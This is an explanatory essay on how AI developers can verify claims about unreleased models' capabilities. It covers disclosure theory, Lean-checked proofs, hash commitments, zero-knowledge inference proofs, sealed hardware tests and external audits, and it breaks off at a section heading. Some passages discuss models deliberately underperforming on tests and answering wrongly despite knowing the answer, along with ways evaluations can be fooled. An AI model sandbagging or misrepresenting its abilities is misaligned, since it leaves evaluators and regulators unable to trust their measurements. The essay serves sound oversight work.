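- Instalment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification or accounting for the chips in data centres.
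- Reducible costs are paid up front but can be recovered over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

Promises, such as a commitment to let outsiders test every new model, mainly signal how a developer intends to act and don't yet provide evidence of what the model can do.

### When silence is bad news

A third branch of the theory assumes that the sender can keep quiet or be vague but cannot lie, because others can check what it says. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples on a box's label, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box without a label is empty. The seller foresees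 this and so states the true number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything relevant. If the buyer has time for only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Likewise, if a launch post gives eight benchmark results out of forty, readers should assume that the other thirty-two are no better than the worst of the eight.

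The argument applies to developers whose best models are at one of five equally likely capability levels, if each developer can prove its level at no cost. An investor values high levels, while a worried regulator is easier on developers at low ones. At first, both assume that a silent developer is average, at level 3. The strongest developers therefore gain by proving their level to the investor. The average among those still silent then falls, which gives the next strongest a reason to prove theirs. With the regulator, the weakest developers disclose first.

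| Step | Silent towards the investor | Investor's estimate of them | Silent towards the regulator | Regulator's estimate of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Levels 1–5 | 3 | Levels 1–5 | 3 |
| After one speaks | Levels 1–4 | 2.5 | Levels 2–5 | 3.5 |
| After two speak | Levels 1–3 | 2 | Levels 3–5 | 4 |
| After three speak | Levels 1–2 | 1.5 | Levels 4–5 | 4.5 |
| After four speak | Level 1 | 1 | Level 5 | 5 |

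An investor therefore takes the same silence to mean level 1, while a regulator takes it to mean level 5. A developer can't choose which of them will read a published result, so it has a reason to say nothing. *Silence is Safest* (Philip Bond and Yao Zeng, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains why. Suppose the developer thinks the investor and the regulator are equally likely to matter more. If it reveals that it is at level 5, it does very well with the investor and very badly with the regulator. If it joins a silent group of strong and weak developers, both audiences treat it as average. Cautious developers prefer the safer outcome, so those at the extremes keep quiet, while those in the middle disclose because they risk little. Bond and Zeng cite research that found a similar pattern among business schools, with top schools the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools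 the most likely.

### Why silence can stay ambiguous

Disclosure also has costs, and for frontier developers the main one is probably that it helps rivals. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises a 1983 result by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia: the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better a firm's news must be before the firm will disclose it. Suppose that disclosing its level to the investor costs a developer the value of 1.2 levels. Developers at levels 4 and 5 still disclose. One at level 3 would be left with 1.8, so it does better by staying silent, because the investor values the silent group at 2. If the cost rises to 1.7 levels, only the developer at level 5 discloses. An investor can then no longer assume the worst about a silent developer. In practice the cost probably rises with capability, since rivals have more to learn from a better model,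 so even the strongest developer may stay silent.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers sometimes withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not change the firm's future earnings. In the better-known theory, managers can stay silent because shareholders do not know whether they have the information.

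Regulators can be in the same position. Suppose half of all developers have tested their models for a dangerous ability, but the regulator can't tell which half. The best guess for a developer that hasn't tested is still level 3. Developers that have tested and found level 4 or 5 can stay silent too, and the regulator's estimate for the whole silent group is only about 3.4. Developers may even prefer not to test, because then they have no results to withhold. A duty to test by a fixed date would make silence more informative.

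### Where upper bounds break the argument

The regulator's half of the table depends on its first step, in which the developer at level 1 proves that it is no higher. Milgrom acknowledged that the economic model took verification to an extreme, because in it the buyer could check statements like "I have reported everything I know." In the apple example, a buyer can count the apples in the box, which verifies "at most six" as easily as "at least six". Nobody can do the same with an AI model's abilities. A demonstration proves only a lower bound, since a developer at level 5 can easily give a level 1 demonstration. The level 1 developer therefore can't prove that it is the weakest, so every developer stays silent and the regulator's estimate remains 3 for all of them. The investor's half of the table still holds because each of its steps requires proof of only a lower bound.

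A regulator that treats every silent developer as level 5 penalises weak developers for not providing a proof they have no way to produce, but treating all silent developers as harmless rewards the strongest ones for staying silent.

Testing by outsiders can help show that a model lacks an ability, but it is weaker evidence than a demonstration that a model has one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that evaluators would find it 60% of the time if it existed. If they find nothing, the probability falls to (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 15%, and this result applies only to the model they tested.

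Anthropic's February risk report shows why it matters which models a claim covers. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. METR pointed out that neither the report nor METR's own review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using that month. The report stated its scope openly, but a reader who assumed it covered every model inside Anthropic would have been wrong about the company's strongest one.

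In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi found the August report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", and was impressed that Anthropic had volunteered alarming information. Such admissions are good evidence for what they admit, because a company has little reason to invent bad news about itself. They are weaker evidence that nothing worse exists, since a developer could admit small faults to make a report look complete.

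### Ten proposals from 2020

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) considers how AI developers could make verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments. It notes that passengers trust aircraft because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than the manufacturer's publicity. The report makes ten recommendations for building something similar for AI.

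Four of these concern institutions: a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), rewards for reporting bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about accidents. Three concern software: records that let investigators reconstruct what a system did, research on interpreting models, and machine learning that protects private data. The last three concern hardware: secure chips, very detailed measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for computing power so that academics can check industry's claims.

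Brundage and colleagues focused mainly on claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy, and conceded that some important claims cannot be verified. The claim that a developer has no stronger model is probably one of them.

The institutional proposals have had the most visible effect on claims about frontier models. Developers now routinely use red teaming, such as Anthropic's 24-hour stress test of Mythos Preview. On accidents, METR has carried out a brief independent investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The hardware proposals seem to have had less influence on how developers support their capability claims.

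Third-party audits have developed furthest. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The answers were still OpenAI's own claims, but a developer takes a bigger risk by lying in a specific answer to an evaluator, who can compare it with test results, than in a general assurance to the public. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

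However careful an auditor is, outsiders can learn from its approval only if it sometimes disagrees with the company. For example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low". METR published both this review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

An auditor can also tell readers whether the information a developer withholds is important. METR left some company information out of the published version of its spring 2026 assessment of four companies, but stated that none of it was important to its conclusions except where the report explicitly noted otherwise. Readers who trust METR therefore do not have to assume that every omission hides something damaging.

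## What can a developer prove without handing over the model?

A developer does not always need an auditor to show what an unreleased model can do. If the model solves a problem that has been open for decades, the developer can publish the solution for experts to check without releasing the model. Cryptography and special hardware can add evidence of when the developer had the solution, which model produced it, and how that model scores on questions it has never seen. These methods can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but not that it can do no more.

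### Mathematical results

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT. This is the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed δ above zero, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. The refutation showed that a faster method exists for any such δ. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the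 refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The author writes out every step of a proof, and a small program accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the program does not have to follow the argument, but only to check that the formal statement it proves means what the author says it means. Mathematicians relied on Lean before AI could write long proofs. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts how the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users in 2021 to validate a complicated proof.

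Checking by computer saved a great deal of reading in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that he used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. There was no ordinary paper, and the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages (Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). On the day of the announcement, no independent mathematician had publicly verified the files, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (EconoTimes, 2026). One day later, the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed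 in Mathlib/Lean Communities*).

Two details make this verification hard to doubt. More than 175,000 modules of code passed the formal checks, and Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that these checks included two independent verifiers, so a bug in one checking program is unlikely to explain the result. Anthropic also did not have to define the problem itself, because an earlier project, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), had put the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis, into Lean's public library. A refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis probably leaves readers more to check, because its formal statement has to define what an algorithm is and how to count its steps.

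### What a correct proof leaves unknown

A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is extremely strong evidence of ability, since no person had managed one in 167 years, but it is less clear whose ability it demonstrates. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler kind of problem to another in which two ideas seemed likely to combine, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The result therefore shows what an expert number theorist can do with this model, but a claim about what the model can do alone needs other evidence.

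The September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, raised the same difficulty. OpenAI stated its results fully in Lean. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that, hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his dealings with OpenAI and about progress he and Alpöge had made by building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. A dispute about credit followed, which Lean could not resolve because it can confirm a theorem but not where the ideas came from.

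Developers can publish more about how much people helped their models. Anthropic reported that Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over eleven days. It said people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so this was evidence of skill at formalising mathematics more than at discovering it.

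A transcript is better evidence than a summary. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's relevant zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) gives the complete transcript of one agent that contributed to the work. Another copy of Claude wrote the agent's instructions. The agent worked for three and a half hours, made 53 tool calls and never used the network, so it could not have looked anything up online. But the transcript leaves out the model's thinking text and covers only one agent in a larger session that a person ran. Readers also have to take Anthropic's word that nobody edited it.

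Outsiders also need to know how many attempts failed. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each open problem it tries. If its developer tries 500 problems, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A model with a 50% chance on each problem could also have a success to report, after only one or two attempts. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. This rules out a single lucky success, but nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many problems the company tried.

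A finished proof also doesn't show how much computing time went into it. A government would want to know whether a result cost a hundred dollars or ten million, because that determines how many similar results the company could produce in a month. And skill at mathematics is weak evidence of skill in other subjects, because developers can automatically reward a model for correct proofs during training, whereas in much of biology they would have to wait for the results of an experiment.

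### Proving when a result existed

Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI released its own refutation. The date matters because a fast algorithm is easier to find once a rival has announced that one exists.

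A developer in this position can prove the date without giving away the discovery by publishing a hash commitment. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. With SHA-3-512, a widely used standard, the code is 512 bits long, which is 128 characters in the usual notation. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable file from its code, or to find two files that share a code. A commitment works as follows:

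1. The developer writes the secret document, d.
2. It draws a random value, r, of a fixed length such as 256 bits.
3. It joins the two, computes the code c = H(r, d) and publishes c somewhere that others will keep a dated copy.
4. Later, it publishes d and r.
5. Anyone can compute H(r, d) and compare it with c. If they match, the developer had the document by the date on which c appeared.

The random value r prevents a rival from guessing the document d. If the document reads "Model M scored 83 out of 100 on test T", a rival could, without r, hash all 101 possible versions in well under a second and see which one matched. With r, the rival would have to try about 10⁷⁷ random values for each version. r's fixed length prevents the developer from later moving the boundary between r and d so that the document begins at a more convenient word.

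Anthropic uses hashes for software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) announced Mythos Preview in April in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, calling the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers, so much of the evidence had to stay secret. The blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticized Anthropic for claiming "thousands" of vulnerabilities without providing a list, a breakdown by severity or a rate of false alarms.

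Anthropic now keeps a public ledger in which each entry contains the SHA-3-512 hash of one finding's details. Until Anthropic has told the software's maintainers, the entry shows only the hash and a date. More details appear as the disclosure progresses. Once the details are public, readers can check them against the original hash to confirm that Anthropic has not replaced a false alarm with a real flaw.

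The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its hashes. Anthropic states that each "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders can therefore rely only on the date the hash became public, and they need an independent copy of the page to establish that date.

The number of hashes proves little on its own, because a company could hash 5,000 documents, half of them worthless, and open only the good ones. Random sampling would help. Suppose an evaluator picks 50 of the 5,000 entries at random, inspects them in confidence and finds all 50 genuine. If fewer than 94% of the entries were genuine, that result would occur less than 5% of the time. A developer could similarly account for failed attempts at mathematical problems by committing to its full list of problems before it starts and opening the whole list at the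 end. It would also have to show that it had not committed to several lists.

A frontier developer might be able to cheat these schemes by using its own unreleased model. Anthropic reports that Claude can find mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms themselves, not only in the software that uses them. If a developer's private model found a way to make two documents with the same hash, the developer could commit to one and reveal the other, and outsiders would not know this was possible. No such attack on SHA-3 is publicly known. A cautious developer could publish two hashes of each document, made with unrelated functions, so that cheating would require two documents that match on both hashes.

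### Proving which model gave an answer

A commitment shows that a document existed, but not that a model wrote it. The company's mathematicians could have written it, or a public model with an enormous amount of computing time. A proof of inference, which is a proof about running a trained model to get an answer, can rule out these explanations. The developer first publishes a commitment C to the model's weights, W. For a prompt x and an answer y, it then proves this statement: "I know weights W that match C, and the model with those weights gives y when it receives x." The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about W beyond the truth of the statement.

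Random tests let a checker verify a huge calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that table A times table B equals table C, and each has 5,000 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes 5,000³, or 125 billion, small multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of 5,000 numbers, v, and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes only 75 million. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, because whoever filled in C could not have known v.

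In this example the checker sees all three tables, which would expose the weights. A zero-knowledge system hides them in roughly these steps:

1. The developer commits to the weights and to the intermediate values of the calculation.
2. It receives random challenges, similar to v, about those values.
3. It answers with combinations of the hidden values, masked by extra random numbers. The answers fit together only if the calculation was correct.
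4. To avoid needing a checker on the line, it derives the challenges from a hash of its own earlier commitments. If it alters a commitment to get an easier challenge, the challenge changes unpredictably.

Replacing live challenges with hashes, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, produces a file that anyone can check later. Cryptographers call this file a zkSNARK. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) used this approach to build a provable version of a DeepSeek model, with proofs of constant size.

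The main obstacle has been computing time. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and infeasible for large models. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve mainly as a way for users to check that the model they asked for hasn't been swapped for another.

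The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100, a common AI chip, can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the same model with a standard program, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

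These figures make a short test practical. For a test of 500 questions, with 1,000 tokens for each question and its answer, one H100 could generate all the proofs in about 75 minutes. The evaluator would download 9.4 GB of proofs and check them in under two and a half hours.

Proofs cannot yet cover long tasks. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that FlashProve limits each request to 1,024 tokens, or around 750 English words, for the prompt and answer together. The abilities that most concern governments require far more. A model that repairs a large program or searches for security flaws may read and write millions of tokens. Without the limit, and at FlashProve's present speed, a two-million-token task would take about five hours to prove on one chip, which would be easily manageable for a developer. The actual time would be longer because each new token requires more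 work as the text before it grows.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that verifies a proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds and produces proofs for 1,855 tokens a minute when it spreads the work over several machines. Attestable has reported 53 tokens a second on one H100 for a model of 31 billion weights, with a sequence of 16,000 tokens. However, noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that in August outsiders could not rerun Attestable's tests, and that the company had not said which proof system it used. The models and hardware differ too much for these speeds to rank the systems.

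FlashProve is easier to inspect because its code is public and its authors proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean. They warn, however, that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, notes that Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

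Some methods require less computation but give a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the developer commits to the whole calculation and then reveals a few randomly chosen parts, which takes milliseconds. Using a different model would change nearly every intermediate value, so checking a few parts would probably expose it, but might miss a change to a single value. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead uses compact fingerprints of a model's internal values, which detected changes to the model, prompt or numerical precision every time in tests. But the checker has to run the same model to compare fingerprints, so the method suits open-weight models, and the developer of a secret model would have to hand over the weights.

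A developer can make misleading claims even with a perfect proof of inference. A secret prompt may contain a mathematician's hints, or the whole answer. The developer could also run the model 10,000 times and publish a proof for the one good response. To prevent both, an evaluator has to choose the prompt, limit the number of attempts and supply the random numbers that the model uses to pick its words.

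### Tests in sealed hardware

A developer can also run a test at nearly normal speed inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of its code and signs the hash with a secret key that only the chip holds. The signed hash identifies the code that is running, and anyone can check the signature with a public key from the chip's manufacturer.

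Companies already sell this as private inference, in which a customer sends an encrypted prompt that only the sealed program can read. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how an auditor compares the hash in the certificate with one computed from the program's public source code. Public logs keep old certificates, so the auditor can later determine what ran on a given day. Intel and NVIDIA make suitable hardware, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

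In a capability test, the evaluator supplies the questions and the developer supplies the weights. Both send their files encrypted to the sealed program, so neither side sees the other's. FlashProve can't keep the questions secret, because the developer has to read them to run the model on them, and they can't be used as secret questions again. The sealed program can also contain tools, such as a place for the model to run code, which a mathematical proof would have to cover step by step.

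Sealed hardware requires outsiders to trust more people. They rely on the manufacturer to design the chip well and keep its signing keys safe. Someone competent must also read the source code, because a program with a hidden back door can still have a valid certificate. Miller describes an experiment in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them, and the reseller OpenRouter disconnected three providers. One of them apparently runs only sealed hardware. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a certificate does not make a whole service secure.

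A more specific weakness is that, according to noze, NVIDIA's declared protection for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Customers who buy private inference may accept that, because the data-centre company has little reason to take a chip apart to read one prompt. A frontier developer that wants to fake a test has a stronger motive, ample expertise and physical access to the chips. The test would therefore be more convincing on machines that a neutral party owns and guards, but the developer would then have to trust that party not to attack the chips and steal its weights.

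### One test from start to finish

A complete test could combine these tools. Suppose a developer wants to show that an unreleased model can answer at least three quarters of a government evaluator's hardest chemistry questions.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, along with the settings it wants: the tools, the computing budget and one attempt per question.
2. The evaluator writes 200 new questions with a marking key, and publishes a commitment to them.
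3. Both sides agree on a test program, publish its source code and compute its hash.
4. The program starts in sealed hardware. Both sides check the certificate against the agreed hash.
5. The evaluator sends the encrypted questions and a number that it will use only once. The developer sends the encrypted weights.
6. The program checks both files against their commitments and stops if either fails to match. Otherwise it runs the model, marks the answers and deletes everything except the score.
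7. The hardware signs a record that contains the program's hash, both commitments, the settings, the one-time number and the score, for example 164 out of 200.
8. The developer publishes the signed record, and anyone can check the signature.

A score of 82% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the result narrowly supports the developer's claim. If the hardware and the program work as intended, the steps rule out several kinds of cheating.

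| What the developer might try | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Let chemists or another model write the answers | The program accepts answers only from the committed weights |
| Train the model on the questions | The developer fixes the weights before the evaluator sends any questions |
| Change the score afterwards | The signature covers the score |
| Run the test twenty times and publish the best score | The evaluator sends the questions and the one-time number for a single run |
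| Suppress a bad score | Nothing, unless the evaluator announces every test that starts |
| Make a strong model look weak | Nothing |
| Keep a stronger model out of the test | Nothing |

The evaluator could also cheat in the developer's favour, by writing easy questions or by leaking them before the developer commits to the weights. Because the evaluator has committed to its questions too, it can reveal them later so that other chemists can judge how hard they were, but then nobody can use them again.

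Nobody has yet made this routine for the largest models. A frontier model may run on many chips, and the certificates have to cover all of them and the connections between them. In a December overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judged that the technical tools for verifying AI work under an international treaty were not ready to deploy. Testing one model with its developer's cooperation is easier, since the developer wants the test to succeed.

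The commitment to the weights can also be useful after the test. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about AI verification, explains that proof of which version is running would let an auditor or user check whether it is the one outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply. If the developer later released the chemistry model, it could prove that customers' answers came from the weights that were tested. It could do the same for work inside the company, but only for the jobs it chose to prove.

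A low score in such a test would be much less informative than a high one. The developer could have trained the model to fail at chemistry before committing to it, or chosen settings that gave it too little time to reason. The signed record would be accurate in either case. It also would not cover any model the developer had not submitted.

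## What does an outside evaluator need in order to confirm a claim?

A low score on a sealed test may mean that the model is weak, that the test is poor or that the developer trained the model to fail. Outside evaluators can often tell these explanations apart if they also learn how the developer built the model and have time to investigate. They usually can't publish everything they see, so the public has to rely partly on their judgement and honesty.

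### What each kind of access can expose

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and only days to test it. Which false claims evaluators fail to catch depends on whether they lack access, information or time.

| What the evaluator gets | A false claim it could expose |
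|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The model can solve this problem |
| A version that never refuses | The model can't help with this attack (it only declines to) |
| Probabilities of each possible answer | The model doesn't know this (it gets it right once in 200 attempts) |
| The ability to train the model further | The model is bad at chemistry (the developer trained it to fail) |
| Training data | The model worked this out (it had seen the answer) |
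| All internal test results | These scores are typical (they are the best of forty) |
| Staff interviews and computing records | This is our strongest model |
| Weeks of testing and a large computing budget | The model fails at long tasks (the tester's tools were faulty) |

With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the model's responses, sometimes including its written reasoning. An evaluator who can read the reasoning may find that the model worked out the right answer and then gave a wrong one, in which case its low score doesn't reflect a lack of ability.

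"Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next token. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 200 attempts. An evaluator who asks 20 times has a 90% chance of never seeing the correct answer. With the probabilities, the evaluator can feed in the correct answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get 1 in 200. This works best for short answers, since a long answer can be worded in many ways.

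"White-box" access covers everything inside the model and lets the evaluator train it further, which is the best defence against a developer hiding an ability. Suppose a model answers 10% of chemistry questions correctly, but 80% of a fresh set after the evaluator has trained it on fifty worked answers. Fifty examples could hardly teach it that much chemistry, so it probably knew most of the material already. The weights can stay on the developer's computers, because the evaluator can work through an interface that permits some of these techniques. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this is still risky for the developer. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model that never refuses.

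Information is easier to provide than deep access to the model, and an evaluator can learn a lot from it quickly. For its September review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic staff member. It relied mainly on these and ran only a few tests of its own. METR could not have produced 212 scores in ten days of testing, but the scores came from Anthropic, whose model it was assessing. An evaluator can reduce its dependence on the developer's scores by repeating a few randomly chosen tests and comparing the results.

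Unpublished documents can also help an evaluator. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts so that METR could check whether the redacted passages contradicted the published ones.

The time evaluators get with a model varies widely. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days, while Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some evaluations last more than twenty working days. With more time, evaluators can write tests for the particular model and repeat those that went wrong. They also need enough computing power to test what the developer claims. An evaluator who has enough for only one attempt at each task can't check a claim about what the model does with a hundred.

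### Why an honest test can understate ability

Even an honest evaluator with a cooperative developer will usually measure less than a model can do, because elicitation is never perfect. If a tester tries ten combinations of prompt, tools and further training, a combination they didn't try may work better.

The shortfall can be large for long tasks, because small faults accumulate. Suppose a model could complete every task in a test, but the tester's software garbles 5% of the model's steps and one garbled step ruins the attempt. The model will score about 36% (0.95²⁰) on 20-step tasks and less than 1% on 100-step tasks. A tester who doesn't read the records of failed attempts could easily conclude that the model can't handle long tasks. The developer's own engineers are less likely to make this mistake, since they may have spent months learning how to get the best from the model.

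A score from single attempts also understates the danger, because an attacker can keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked. A model that breaks into a system in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

Tests can also be too easy to show where a model's ability ends. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so METR could not establish the bound without more hard tasks. The set was also too small to measure modest improvements, because the score of a model that solves half the tasks has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

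METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. It also knew how earlier models had progressed, and Anthropic had supplied a little more evidence that Mythos 5 roughly followed the same trend. This is a reasonable way to set an upper bound on a model's ability, but it depends on judgement, and the bound could be wrong if ability jumped suddenly.

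### How much deception could an audit detect?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. At low levels the auditor depends largely on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter.

| Level | What the auditor does | Reliance on the company's honesty | Status in January 2026 |
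|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system, largely with information from the company | Heavy | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information and considers risks across the company | Reduced | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | Low | Not yet feasible |
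| AAL-4 | Checks thoroughly enough to rule out significant deception | None on important matters | Not yet feasible |

A developer could submit one model for an audit and hide a stronger one. An AAL-1 auditor would test the first model and probably find nothing wrong. An AAL-2 auditor might notice that the computing records are inconsistent, or hear about the second model from an employee. A few senior people with consistent false records could perhaps still fool this auditor. The levels that would reliably catch them do not exist in practice, so an audit today can't rule out a well-organised lie about what other models the company has.

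Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover whole companies, including their internal deployment. They would attach explicit conditions to each finding, and the finding would lapse when any of those conditions no longer held. An attestation that none of a company's models can design a pathogen, for example, might expire when the company finishes its next large training run.

### When a government does the testing

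Governments have tested unreleased models since at least 2024, when the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October. (The US body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one is the AI Security Institute.) Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes tests of the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and of how well its safeguards worked. Each institute ran its own tests, so a fault in one set would not necessarily affect the other.

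The institutes published their methods in detail, including the instructions the US team gave to an automated marker. Other researchers can therefore judge how good the tests were. But the report appeared in November, after the model's public release. Before the release, only the two governments and Anthropic had the results.

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute's tests were voluntary. Under such an agreement, a developer can decline to submit a model that it doesn't plan to sell, so the tests provide little evidence about its other models.

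Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, time and information. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. They suggest black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access and substantial information for a significantly more capable model, and white-box access and comprehensive information for a much larger advance in capability.

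Unlike a private evaluator, a government can also compare a model's advice on weapons with classified knowledge, and it doesn't need the developer's money. But it may be lenient with a company if it wants its national industry to lead.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

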